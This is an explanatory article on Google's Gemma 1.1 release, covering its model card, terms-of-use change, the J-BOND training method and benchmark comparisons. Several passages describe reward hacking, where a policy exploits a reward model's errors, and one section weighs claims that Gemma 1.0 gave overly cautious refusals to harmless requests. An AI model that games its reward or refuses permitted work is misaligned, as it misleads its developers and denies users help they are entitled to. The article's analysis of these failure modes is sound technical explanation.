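# Gemma 1.1: Google's April 2024 Update and the Revised Gemma Model Card

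## What Gemma 1.1 was and which faults it addressed

Gemma 1.1 is a pair of small language models that Google released on 5 April 2024. They update the conversational versions of the first Gemma models, released six weeks earlier. Google attributed most of the improvement to a new way of training on human preferences. Google also fixed two faults in how the earlier models held a conversation. In the same week, it changed one clause of Gemma's terms of use.

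Google released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024, though they became known as Gemma 1.0 only after 1.1 appeared. According to Google's launch announcement, *Gemma*, they share research and technology with Gemini, the company's flagship family, and can run on a laptop. They came in two sizes, 2B and 7B, named for their roughly two and seven billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns). Lambert (2024), in *Google ships it*, a newsletter post from the day after the launch, put the 7B model's true total well above eight billion. He also reported that the larger model was trained on six trillion tokens, or word fragments, and the smaller on two trillion.

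Each size had two versions, a base model and an instruction-tuned model, which Google marks with the letters IT. The base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with another question. The IT model is the base model trained further to answer requests and hold conversations. Gemma 1.1 updated only the IT models.

Google published the weights of all four, meaning their trained parameters, so that anyone who accepted its terms could run and modify them. This is usually called "open weights", and it is more restrictive than "open source". Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), published on launch day, explains that an open-source licence lets users modify software for any purpose, whereas developers who use Gemma agree to avoid harmful uses. Google gave the risk of malicious use as its reason. Open weights also affect updates. A company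 that serves a model from its own computers can replace it overnight, but Google releases a new Gemma as a new set of files, and users keep the old ones until they switch.

Most of what Google has published about the update is on a model card, a public document that describes a model's data, tests, intended uses, limits and risks. The card for the 2B version of Gemma 1.1 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is typical. It covers the kinds of training text (web pages, code, mathematics), how that text was filtered, the hardware, benchmark scores, safety tests and known weaknesses, and it includes sample code for running the model. The release notes for Gemma 1.1 are near the top.

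### How a base model learns to converse

Turning a base model into an instruction-tuned (IT) model begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and continue training the base model to predict the next token, now on these examples. The model learns the form of a helpful answer by imitation, but imitation does not teach it which of two passable answers people would prefer.

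A reward model supplies that signal. Human raters compare two answers to the same request, and the reward model, a separate network, learns to score answers so that the preferred one tends to score higher. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%.

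The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The fine-tuned model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy trained solely to maximise its score will end up producing answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert reported that for Gemma 1.0 Google used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992, with a KL penalty that tied the policy to the instruction-tuning data. Google used a new RLHF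 method for Gemma 1.1, but did not name or describe it in the release notes on the model card.

### The release and what stayed the same

Google also described the first models in a technical report, the Gemma Team's *Gemma* (2024). The report is dated the day of the launch, and Lambert quoted from it on 22 February, but it did not appear on the preprint server arXiv until 13 March.

Google released Gemma 1.1 some days before announcing it. The company's log, *Gemma releases*, has entries for both 5 and 9 April, and the first is Gemma 1.1. TechTarget, a technology publisher, gives 5 April as the release date. The new 2B model's repository already existed that day, since a Hugging Face employee, pcuenq, merged a change to its description page in *Update README*. The 9 April entry fits CodeGemma, a set of programming models built on Gemma. *CodeGemma* (2024) gives that date for the publication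 of the first three models. Two Google product managers, Warkentin and Fine (2024), announced Gemma 1.1 to developers the same day in *Gemma Family Expands with Models Tailored for Developers and Researchers*, in a short paragraph below the news about CodeGemma and another new model, RecurrentGemma.

Google did not replace the base models. The 2B card's table of the family lists the original base models beside the new IT models, and Google's *Gemma 1.1*, a short card for the 7B model in the format of the Keras software library, pairs them the same way. Version numbers on other releases can mislead. CodeGemma had its own version 1.1 in May 2024, and NVIDIA's *Gemma 7B Base*, a repackaging of the original base model, is also numbered 1.1, apparently as a count of NVIDIA's own packages.

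The old IT models also stayed available, as Google had promised in the release notes. Google called the update an improvement "for most use cases" and encouraged users to test it in their own applications. It did not say whether the new training had started from the same fine-tuned model as before. A user asked about this in the discussion forum on Google's Hugging Face page for the larger model, *gemma-1.1-7b-it*.

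### What the release notes claim

The notes on the 2B card attribute "substantial gains" in quality, coding, factuality, instruction following and multi-turn conversation to a "novel RLHF method". The larger model's notes use the same wording, judging by the copy on hosting company DeepInfra's page, *gemma-1.1-7b-it*. Neither set of notes gives figures for the gains, and the rest of the 2B card does little to supply them.

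The notes do not define "quality", so that claim is too vague to check. The card's coding scores, on the standard tests HumanEval and MBPP, are for the base models, which did not change. For factuality, the current card compares the old and new IT models on a single test, TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The 7B model rose from 31.81 to 45.34, while the 2B model slipped from 44.84 to 44.24. The card has no tests of instruction following or long conversations. For those, readers need the revised technical report, which gives win rates from human comparisons.

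Google then lists two fixes. One is that it "made sure that model responses don't always start with 'Sure,'", though this wording allows that they may still often do so. The habit is mostly trivial in a chat window. It matters more to a developer who asks the model for a single word or a block of code and feeds the result straight into another program, which then has to remove the opening. Google gave no cause. One plausible guess is that the reward model scored agreeable openings slightly higher and RLHF turned this slight preference into a near-universal one, since optimising against a score tends to magnify such quirks.

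The other fix was for "a bug in multi-turn conversations". The model keeps no memory between replies, so each time the user writes something, the software feeds in the whole conversation so far as one string of text, with special markers to show who wrote what.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, gets the reply "Paris", and then asks how many people live there. To generate the second reply, the network receives a string that starts with a marker for the beginning of the text. The first question follows as a turn, which consists of an opening marker, the word "user", a line break, the question and a closing marker. The reply "Paris" has the same format, with "model" in place of "user", and the second question follows as another "user" turn. The string ends with an opening marker and the word "model", and the network generates its answer from that point. The word "there" can refer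 to Paris only because the string still contains the first exchange.

The format has only these two roles. Many other chat models also accept a "system" role for a developer's standing instructions. Using that role with Gemma produces an error, and one thread on the 7B model's forum has the error message as its title.

A fault in this packing can leave the first reply intact and spoil the later ones. For instance, if the software dropped the closing marker after the model's reply, the user's next question would run on from that reply as though the model had written both. The same mistake in the training examples would affect the model's weights, and correcting the software would not fix them. Such mistakes are easy to make. The sample code on the 2B card has to turn off the automatic insertion of special markers because the chat template has already put one at the beginning, and the default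 setting would add a second.

The fault Google fixed is unknown because Google did not describe it. The release notes mention it in half a sentence, Warkentin and Fine wrote only that the company had "fixed bugs", and none of the thread titles on the 7B model's forum identifies it. This also makes it unclear what caused the fifth claimed gain, better handling of long conversations. Any improvement over the previous version may come from the new training method or from the fix, and the release notes don't give enough information to tell which.

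### The claim about overly cautious answers

Gemma 1.1 is also reputed to give fewer overly cautious answers, meaning refusals or warnings in reply to harmless requests. This seems plausible. Google had used RLHF on the first IT models partly to align them with "responsible behaviors". Such training can make models too cautious, and a new round of it could have corrected this.

Google's own announcements do not support it, however. The release notes on the 2B card, the announcement of 9 April and the Keras card for the 7B model do not mention refusals or caution. The "Sure," fix is not evidence for it either, because opening every answer with "Sure," makes a model sound agreeable, which is nearly the opposite of sounding overcautious.

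Gemma launched in the same week that Google was apologising for Gemini's image generator, which had produced racially diverse Nazis, so the two may be confused. Lambert discussed both in one post and treated the Gemini episode as a case of bias correction applied too strongly. His criticism was of Gemini's images, and it does not show that users found Gemma 1.0 too cautious in text. Without a statement from Google, the claim has to rest on outside tests that count refusals before and after the update.

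### The change to the terms of use

In its 9 April announcement, Google also said it had updated its terms after developer feedback "to provide more flexibility", without saying which terms. A comparison of the original text, which survives on NVIDIA's page, with the *Gemma Terms of Use* as modified on 1 April 2024 shows one substantive change, in clause 4.1. The original clause allowed Google to update Gemma from time to time and added that "you must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". The April version removes that requirement but still allows Google to make updates.

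The objection to that duty dates from launch day. In *21st February 2024*, an entry on his link blog, the software developer Willison (2024) wrote that a major benefit of running a model oneself is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts, and that he was "not thrilled" by the clause. He then found nearly the same sentence in the licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion and in the Open RAIL-M licence from BigScience, a research collaboration that developed licences with restrictions on use. Lambert traced the clause to the same family of licences and added that later models such as StarCoder used a modified licence that omitted it, because open-source developers had objected.

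Google never named the clause or its critics, so we can only infer that the complaint led to the change. The inference is fairly safe, because nothing else of substance in the terms changed and the timing fits. Gemma 1.1 was the first update to the instruction-tuned models, and under the February wording its release would have required everyone with a working Gemma 1.0 application to make reasonable efforts to switch. Google removed that requirement four days before the release. This let Google leave the old model available and advise users to test the new one first without contradicting its own terms.

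The terms became no more flexible than this. Developers who passed Gemma on still had to impose Google's use restrictions on the next user, and Google kept the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believed to break the agreement. Both provisions remain in Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, which still govern the earlier models and include the shortened clause 4.1. In April 2026, Google moved its newest models to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (*Gemma 4*, 2026).

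## How the new training method works

Google trained Gemma 1.1 with an algorithm called J-BOND, which it did not name publicly until July 2024. The original technical report, *Gemma* (February 2024), says that the first instruction-tuned models were trained with a variant of REINFORCE and a KL penalty. The April revision instead mentions "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" without naming it. In July, *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced J-BOND and reported at the end of its experiments that the algorithm had produced Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, along with the RecurrentGemma models and CodeGemma 1.1. This attribution is credible because the paper's first three authors are also core contributors to the Gemma report.

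BOND stands for Best-of-N Distillation. Best-of-N improves a model's answers by generating several, scoring them with the reward model and keeping the top one. Distillation means training a model to reproduce the results of a procedure that takes more computation. J-BOND trains the model to answer in one attempt roughly as it would if it made two attempts and kept the better one, then repeats the process from the improved model.

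### The older method: REINFORCE with a KL penalty

Both methods need a reward model. Google trained its reward model on comparisons of English-language answers, using the preference formula given earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model.

The older method then looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL term is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers. π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and the logarithm is natural. If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty on that answer is 0.23 points of reward.

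REINFORCE optimizes this objective by trial and error. The policy generates an answer, and the algorithm computes a score, which is the answer's reward minus the penalty. It compares this score with a baseline, such as the score of another answer to the same request. It then adjusts the weights to make the answer more probable if it scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below.

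In theory, the best policy under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's reward. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the best policy gives that answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but β still determines how strongly it favors higher-scoring answers.

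If β is too small, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, a failure known as reward hacking, and may also lose abilities it had before. If β is too large, the policy barely changes and the raters' preferences have little effect. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Developers therefore tend to find it by running the training several times with different values.

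### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N draws N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. According to Sessa and colleagues, earlier work had found that it increases reward a lot while departing only slightly from the starting model. The drawback is that every reply takes about N times as much computation.

Its effect on the probability of each answer has an almost exact formula. Let p(y) be the share of the starting model's answers to the same request that y beats. For y to be the winner, one of the N draws must be y and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The winning draw can come in any of N positions, so

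probability under Best-of-N ≈ π_ref(y) × N × p(y)^(N−1)

The approximation is close when the model rarely generates exactly the same answer twice, which is normal for all but very short answers. An answer that beats 80% of the alternatives has a weight of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at N = 2, so Best-of-2 returns it 1.6 times as often as the starting model would. At N = 4 its weight rises a little, to 4 × 0.8³, or about 2.05. The weight of an answer that beats only 20% falls from 0.4 at N = 2 to about 0.03 at N = 4, which nearly eliminates it.

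Sessa and colleagues show that this distribution also solves a problem of the older kind, in which the reward is log p(y), apart from a small correction for repeated answers, and β is 1/(N − 1). Increasing N therefore has the same effect as lowering β: it weakens the tie to the starting model.

With the new reward, only the ranking of answers matters, not the scale of their scores. The logarithm also penalises bad answers more than it favours excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median raises log p by 1.61, while moving from the median to the 90th percentile adds only 0.59. The paper conjectures that both properties make reward hacking less likely. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it directly, and a policy can still exploit an answer that the reward model wrongly ranks first.

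The method trains the policy to match Best-of-2 and repeats the process, instead of training it to match Best-of-N directly for a large N. Direct training takes a lot of computation, and raising an estimate of p to a high power magnifies small errors. Applying Best-of-2 to a model that already behaves like Best-of-2 gives Best-of-4, and ten rounds would give Best-of-1,024.

This agrees with the earlier numbers. After one round, the answer that beat 80% of the original alternatives beats only 64% of the new ones (0.8 squared), because the alternatives have improved. Its weight in the second round is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, and 1.6 × 1.28 gives the same 2.05 as before.

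### One training step of J-BOND

J-BOND uses two copies of the model, called the policy and the anchor. The anchor starts out identical to the policy and then follows it slowly. For each request in a batch, the policy generates one answer and the anchor generates two, and the reward model scores all three.

Suppose the two anchor answers score 2.0 and 3.5. The first part of the update imitates the 3.5 answer by making the policy more likely to produce it, as supervised fine-tuning would with an example written by a person. Over many requests, this reduces the forward KL divergence, which is large when Best-of-2 often gives answers that the policy rarely gives. But imitation alone tends to spread the policy over too many kinds of answer.

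The second part evaluates the policy's own answer. If the answer scores below both anchor answers, say 1.5, it receives a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77. Otherwise it receives zero, whether it scores 2.6 or 5.0. The algorithm then subtracts log(π(y) / π_anchor(y)) from this reward. This is the same kind of penalty as in the older method, but measured from the anchor. The algorithm uses the result to make a REINFORCE-style update. With a baseline taken from the rest of the batch, a reward of zero can still make an answer more probable, because some of the other answers will have received −2.77.

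This second part reduces the backward KL divergence, which is large when the policy often gives answers that Best-of-2 rarely gives. Used alone, it can make the policy collapse onto a few safe answers.

The ideal reward is log p(y), but three answers are far too few to estimate p for each request. The constant −log 16 was therefore chosen to make the crude reward correct on average for a median answer, where p = 0.5. Such an answer loses to any one anchor answer half the time and to both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25 × −2.77 = −0.69, which equals log 0.5.

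The match is only approximate elsewhere. At p = 0.2 the expected reward is −1.77, against an ideal of −1.61, and at p = 0.8 it is −0.11, against −0.22. The gap is largest as p approaches 0, where the ideal reward falls without limit and the crude one stops at −2.77. The authors also tried giving a separate reward to answers that fall between the two anchor answers and saw no gain.

J-BOND adds the two parts together. A weighted average of the forward and backward divergences is called a Jeffreys divergence, which gives the method its J. The authors weighted the two equally and first tested the mixture on a smaller problem, using a T5 language model that summarised news articles. The equal mixture brought the policy close to Best-of-N by both measures, whereas training on either one alone did poorly on the other. The mixture also raised the ranking of the policy's answers about as much as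 the backward part alone did, and more than imitation alone.

Another KL term, with adjustable strength γ, discourages the policy from moving far from the anchor in any one step. In tests on Gemma 2B with γ from 0 to 2, higher values made the policy move away from the starting model more slowly and could improve the balance between reward and KL.

Last, after each step, the anchor's weights become a blend of the old anchor and the new policy. With a blending rate of 0.02, the anchor moves 2% of the way to the policy each time. In tests on Gemma 7B, reward rose as fast with this method as with copying the whole policy into the anchor every 50 steps, but the gradual updates left the policy much closer to the starting model.

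The moving anchor is the biggest practical difference from the older method, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed anchor, so the reward eventually levels off. In J-BOND the anchor moves during training, so the reward can keep rising. The developer no longer has to choose β in advance but has to decide when to stop, and a run that continues too long could presumably still end in reward hacking.

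### Tests against REINFORCE

For the main test in the July 2024 paper, Sessa and colleagues started with a supervised fine-tuned version of Gemma 7B and trained it on conversational requests, using a large existing reward model. They ran J-BOND with an anchor rate of 0.02 and compared it with REINFORCE at four penalty strengths (β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1). REINFORCE generated two answers per request and used each as the baseline for the other.

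The four REINFORCE runs differed greatly. With a stronger penalty, the policy gained less reward and stayed closer to the starting model. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL divergence from the starting model grew almost linearly. For the same KL divergence, J-BOND gained more reward than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

This is good evidence that J-BOND is the more efficient optimiser and needs less tuning, but weak evidence about the answers people receive. The plotted reward comes from the same model that J-BOND was training against, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors would also score well. A small KL divergence suggests that the policy has kept most of its old abilities, but it does not measure them, and a small change in probabilities can alter something users care about, such as how every answer opens.

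In the abstract, the authors also claimed that BOND improved results on several benchmarks compared with other RLHF algorithms. The July version gives no benchmark scores to support this. For the finished models, it refers to the win rates in the Gemma report. Those compare Gemma 1.1 with a competitor's model, so they cannot show how BOND compares with other training algorithms.

In *BOND* (2025), the expanded version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues later reported scores for the Gemma 7B policies from the REINFORCE comparison. They used Google's Gemini to compare the policies' answers with those of three open models from the French company Mistral, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). They also tested the policies on four standard benchmarks, without giving them worked examples.

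| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Average rating against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average rating against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), % | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics), % | 26.8 | 28 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks), % | 53.3 | 54.1 |

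J-BOND scores higher than REINFORCE in every row, so the authors can fairly call its advantage consistent. They also call it significant, which is harder to accept for the ratings, where the gaps are 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale three points wide and they give no margins of error. The gain on GSM8K is much larger, at almost nine points. REINFORCE's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The authors tested several checkpoints, or saved stages of training, for each method and reported the best, which tends to raise both methods' scores. No human raters took part in this comparison.

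The ICLR version adds two tests on Gemma 7B. One varied the weighting of the forward and backward parts, and the equal mixture gave the best balance of reward and KL. This result supports the design more directly than the summarisation test.

The other test compared J-BOND with VBON, a similar method that Amini and colleagues had developed at the same time. VBON uses only the backward part and needs a fixed N. J-BOND had the better balance against VBON with values of N from 4 to 512. However, the J-BOND team tested its own variant of VBON, using J-BOND's crude reward, because the original method's estimates of p required too much computation for training on this scale. The original VBON might have done better or worse.

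### What Google has not disclosed about Gemma 1.1

The ICLR version drops the sentence about Gemma 1.1, so the July 2024 version is the source for the link between the algorithm and the released models. There is no sign that the authors withdrew the claim. They may have cut the sentence to save space, since they moved other material to the appendix for that reason.

The algorithm is only part of the training recipe. Google has not released the reward model used for Gemma 1.1 or the human comparisons behind it, and it has not said whether either changed after Gemma 1.0. J-BOND can only push the policy towards whatever the reward model ranks highly, so if Google also improved the reward model between February and April, some or all of the gains could have come from that.

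The final settings are also unknown. The papers give anchor rates and penalty strengths for experiments but do not link any of them to the released 2B or 7B model. They do not say how long Google trained those models or how it chose when to stop. The April revision of *Gemma* says only that the Gemma Team used a more capable model as an automatic rater to tune the settings and limit reward hacking.

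Google has published no test that separates the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the other changes. Such a test would train Gemma 1.1 twice, once with REINFORCE and once with J-BOND, using the same data, reward model and conversation fix. The ICLR comparison comes closest because it changes the algorithm while keeping the same starting policy and reward model. However, it used research runs, and its REINFORCE policy was not Gemma 1.0. The comparison makes it reasonable to believe that J-BOND contributed to the improvement in Gemma 1.1, but it provides no way to estimate how much.

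### Use in later Gemma models

Google kept the method for at least one later generation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Gemma 3's reinforcement learning phase relied on "improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP, but does not explain how Google improved BOND. WARM trains several reward models and averages their weights into one, which should make the result harder to exploit. WARP averages policies in a similar way.

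The reward had also changed by then. Gemma 3 was trained with averaged reward models based on human feedback, and also with rewards from running the code it wrote and checking its answers to mathematics problems against known solutions. These last two rewards are much harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. Gemma 3 also learned from a larger instruction-tuned model, so its gains over earlier versions provide little evidence about the effect of BOND alone.

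It is less clear whether Gemma 4 was trained with BOND. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the approach to training after the base model as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with one main difference, a thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report does not mention BOND or cite the paper. Sessa is again a core contributor, and "similar" may well include some descendant of the algorithm, but Google has not confirmed this.

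## What the comparisons with other models show

The main evidence that Gemma 1.1 improved on Gemma 1.0 is a human study in the April revision of *Gemma*. The study found a substantial gain for the 7B model and a small one for the 2B model, and results on an outside benchmark are broadly consistent with this. The evidence for the specific gains Google claimed in coding, factuality and long conversations is much weaker.

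### Google's human study

Google compared its models with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open model about the size of the larger Gemma. Raters compared Gemma's and Mistral's answers to the same prompt and could call a tie. About 1,000 prompts tested how well the models followed instructions, including in creative writing and coding. About 400 others tested "basic safety protocols". Google had kept both sets out of the training data.

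The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so 50% means the two models are level. On instruction following, Gemma 1.1 7B won 52.2% of comparisons, tied 18.1% and lost 29.8%. Its win rate is therefore 52.2 + 9.05, or about 61.2%.

The April revision also includes the Gemma 1.0 results in an appendix. The brackets below show 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from a limited number of ratings.

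| Test and model size | Gemma 1.0 | Gemma 1.1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, 7B | 51.7% (49.6–53.8) | 61.2% (59.3–63.0) | 9.5 |
| Instruction following, 2B | 41.6% (39.5–43.7) | 45.0% (43.1–46.9) | 3.4 |
| Safety, 7B | 58.0% (55.9–60.1) | 63.5% (60.7–66.1) | 5.5 |
| Safety, 2B | 56.5% (54.4–58.6) | 60.1% (57.3–62.8) | 3.6 |

On instruction following, the 7B model went from roughly level with Mistral to clearly ahead. Its losses fell from 39.1% to 29.8% and its ties hardly changed, so wins replaced losses. On safety, its wins rose by 8.6 points but its losses fell by only 2.3, so most of the new wins replaced ties. The 2B model still lost to Mistral more often than it won on instruction following, though Mistral is about three times its size.

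The intervals for the two 7B models do not overlap on either test, which is strong evidence of a real difference. The 2B intervals do overlap, but this does not rule out a difference, because two estimates are rarely wrong by their full margins in opposite directions at once. For independent estimates, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. On instruction following, the 2B margins of 2.1 and 1.9 points combine to about 2.8. The gain of 3.4 points is larger than that, so it is probably real. On safety, the gain of 3.6 points barely exceeds the combined margin of about 3.5.

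These margins may be too narrow. By the usual formula for a percentage, they imply about 2,100 ratings on each test for Gemma 1.0, and about 2,600 on instruction following and 1,200 on safety for Gemma 1.1. There were only about 1,000 instruction-following prompts and 400 safety prompts, so raters presumably judged many of them more than once. Repeated ratings of the same prompt tend to agree, so they add less information than ratings of new prompts. If Google treated all the ratings as independent, the true uncertainty is larger, and the 2B safety gain could easily be due to chance.

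The different numbers of ratings also suggest that Google tested the two versions in separate studies. The report does not say whether the raters, instructions or conditions were the same. If the second group of raters judged Mistral more harshly, Gemma 1.1 would look better without having improved. The prompts are private, so nobody outside Google can repeat the studies.

Google did not publish a direct comparison of 1.0 with 1.1 either. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Google used for its reward model, gives a rough estimate that raters would prefer the new 7B model's answer to the old one's about 60% of the time on instruction following, and the new 2B model's about 53%. This assumes that preferences are consistent across opponents, which may not be true if, for instance, Gemma 1.1 improved mainly on the kinds of request that Mistral handles badly.

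A win rate also doesn't show why raters preferred an answer. Some may have preferred answers that no longer opened with "Sure," and that preference would count as better instruction following in the results. For the safety prompts, the report does not explain what made an answer better, so the gain could reflect better judgment or just more refusals.

### The same algorithm on a different architecture

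Google also trained RecurrentGemma with J-BOND and tested it against the same Mistral model. In *RecurrentGemma* (2024), Google's Griffin, RLHF and Gemma teams report these win rates:

| Model | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 43.7% (41.8–45.6) | 59.8% (57.1–62.6) |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | 59.3% (57.4–61.2) | 59.9% (57.1–62.6) |

The study used prompt sets of the same sizes as the Gemma 1.1 study, and its margins are almost identical, so Google probably ran both studies similarly.

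RecurrentGemma compresses text into a memory of fixed size, whereas a standard model like Gemma stores information about every earlier token and so uses more memory as the text gets longer. Google also trained both sizes of RecurrentGemma on fewer tokens, two trillion compared with three trillion for Gemma 2B and six trillion for Gemma 7B.

Despite this, the 9B model's win rate on instruction following is close to that of Gemma 1.1 7B and well above the 51.7% of Gemma 1.0 7B. A better base model is unlikely to be the reason, because RecurrentGemma 9B averages 56.1 on the standard benchmarks for base models and Gemma 7B averages 56.9. This makes it more likely that the gain in Gemma 1.1 came from the later training rather than from luck with one model.

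The results show that the whole recipe works on two architectures, but J-BOND's contribution is unclear because there is no RecurrentGemma trained with REINFORCE for comparison.

### An outside test of all four models

Arena-Hard is an automatic benchmark that has scored both sizes of both versions. Li, Chiang and colleagues built it from 200,000 requests typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models (*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They sorted the requests by topic, used language models to find the clearest and most demanding ones, and drew two from each of 250 topics. Most of the 500 prompts are technical problems.

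GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from an older version of GPT-4. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges can favor an answer because of its position. The score is the estimated win rate against the older GPT-4, so small models score low.

The only Gemma version on the first leaderboard was 1.0. The group's later paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), added Gemma 1.1. The figures below come from the November 2024 tables in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2023), the benchmark's code repository. The adjusted score corrects for response length and for formatting such as headings and lists, because both can sway a judge.

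| Model | Score | Adjusted score | Average answer in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 7.5 (6.3–8.8) | 7.1 (5.8–8.3) | 378 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 12.1 (10.8–13.4) | 11.5 (10.0–12.8) | 341 |
| Gemma 1.0 2B | 3.0 (2.4–3.6) | 2.9 (2.3–3.6) | 369 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 3.4 (2.8–4.2) | 3.5 (3.0–4.3) | 316 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 12.6 (10.9–14.0) | 15.2 (13.6–17.2) | 541 |

The 7B model clearly improved. Its answers became shorter, and adjusting for style barely changes the gain, so GPT-4 Turbo was not just rating longer or more heavily formatted answers higher. The 2B model's gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

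The same Bradley–Terry estimate as before implies that the judge would prefer the new 7B model to the old one about 63% of the time, and the new 2B model to the old one about 53% of the time. Google's study implied 60% and 53%. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so their agreement is the best reason to believe that the improvement is real and about as large as Google reported.

Google's raters preferred Gemma 1.1 7B to Mistral, but on Arena-Hard the two models are about level, and Mistral is ahead after the adjustment for style. Gemma's lead in Google's study may therefore depend on the kind of prompt or the judge.

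Li and colleagues found 89.1% agreement between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena's human rankings, but the twenty models they tested did not include Gemma. They also warn that the model acting as Arena-Hard's judge can favor answers like its own.

### Coding, factuality and refusals

Neither test gives a separate score for coding, though both include coding prompts. The coding and mathematics scores on Google's *Model Page* are for the unchanged base models. *Gemma* also includes six benchmarks that Hugging Face ran independently, one of them in mathematics, but it gives only one set of scores for Gemma 7B and doesn't compare versions. No published before-and-after score therefore supports Google's claim of better coding.

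Google compared factuality on TruthfulQA, but the model card and the technical report differ on which size of model improved. An outside test suggests a slight decline instead. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) measures how often a model adds unsupported claims when it summarizes a short document, usually a news article. Vectara, which sells AI search tools, asks each model for a summary based only on the document and uses another model to detect unsupported claims.

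In the April 2025 version, 14.8% of Gemma 1.0 7B's summaries contained such claims, compared with 17.0% for Gemma 1.1 7B. The scores cover 831 documents, so the difference is about 18 summaries and could be due to chance. But Gemma 1.1 7B's summaries averaged 64 words, compared with 113 for Gemma 1.0 7B, and shorter summaries have less room for errors. If the two models were equally accurate per sentence, Gemma 1.1 7B should have had the lower rate. Gemma 1.1 2B had a much higher rate, 27.8%, but the table doesn't include Gemma 1.0 2B for comparison.

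This is evidence against a large gain in one kind of factuality, sticking to a supplied document. Gemma 1.1 could still have improved at answering correctly from memory. The detector can also make mistakes. Vectara's *HHEM*, a post from soon after Gemma's launch, reports a rate of 7.5% for the first Gemma, but it used an earlier detector, so comparing that figure with the 17.0% for Gemma 1.1 would greatly exaggerate the decline.

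The leaderboard also records how often a model produces a summary at all, and both 7B versions did so every time, even for ordinary news articles that other models refused to summarize. This test is too easy to show whether Gemma 1.1 became less cautious. XSTest and OR-Bench would test this better because they contain harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Gemma* reports results for neither, and its safety win rates cannot replace them, since a model that refuses too much could still do well on prompts about harmful behavior.

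### Gemma 2 and the first scores for long conversations

Google first published a score for long conversations when it released the next generation of Gemma. For *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team asked raters to hold conversations with Gemma 1.1 7B and three new models, following 500 set scenarios such as making a plan or learning about a subject. The conversations averaged 8.4 user turns. Raters then scored from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were and how well the conversation had achieved its goal.

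The team also ran two tests with single prompts. One measured how often a model followed every instruction in a prompt, and the other compared its answers to safety prompts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Model | Followed every instruction | Safety win rate against GPT-4o | Satisfaction | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.3% ± 1.9 | 42.8% | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.5% ± 1.8 | 57.5% | 3.64 | 3.88 |
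| Gemma 2 9B | 34.1% ± 3.0 | 57.8% | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.7% ± 2.3 | 55.0% | 4.20 | 4.24 |

Gemma 1.1 7B's scores here are far below its earlier 61.2% and 63.5% because the tests are different. The instruction test doesn't compare the model with an opponent and gives no credit for partial success. The safety test compares it with GPT-4o, which was a much stronger opponent on safety than Mistral.

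The conversation scores show that Gemma 1.1 had a lot of room for improvement. Even the 2B Gemma 2 model, about a third of its size, scored higher on both measures, and the team found that all the Gemma 2 models were better at maintaining the quality of their answers throughout a conversation. The scores do not show whether Gemma 1.1 improved on 1.0, because the team did not include the older model.

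The training algorithm is unlikely to explain most of this difference, since the team used one similar to Gemma 1.1's. Among other things, the team changed the base models, the training examples and the format that marks the end of a reply. It also used a new reward model, which was about ten times larger than the model being trained and focused more on conversations with several turns.

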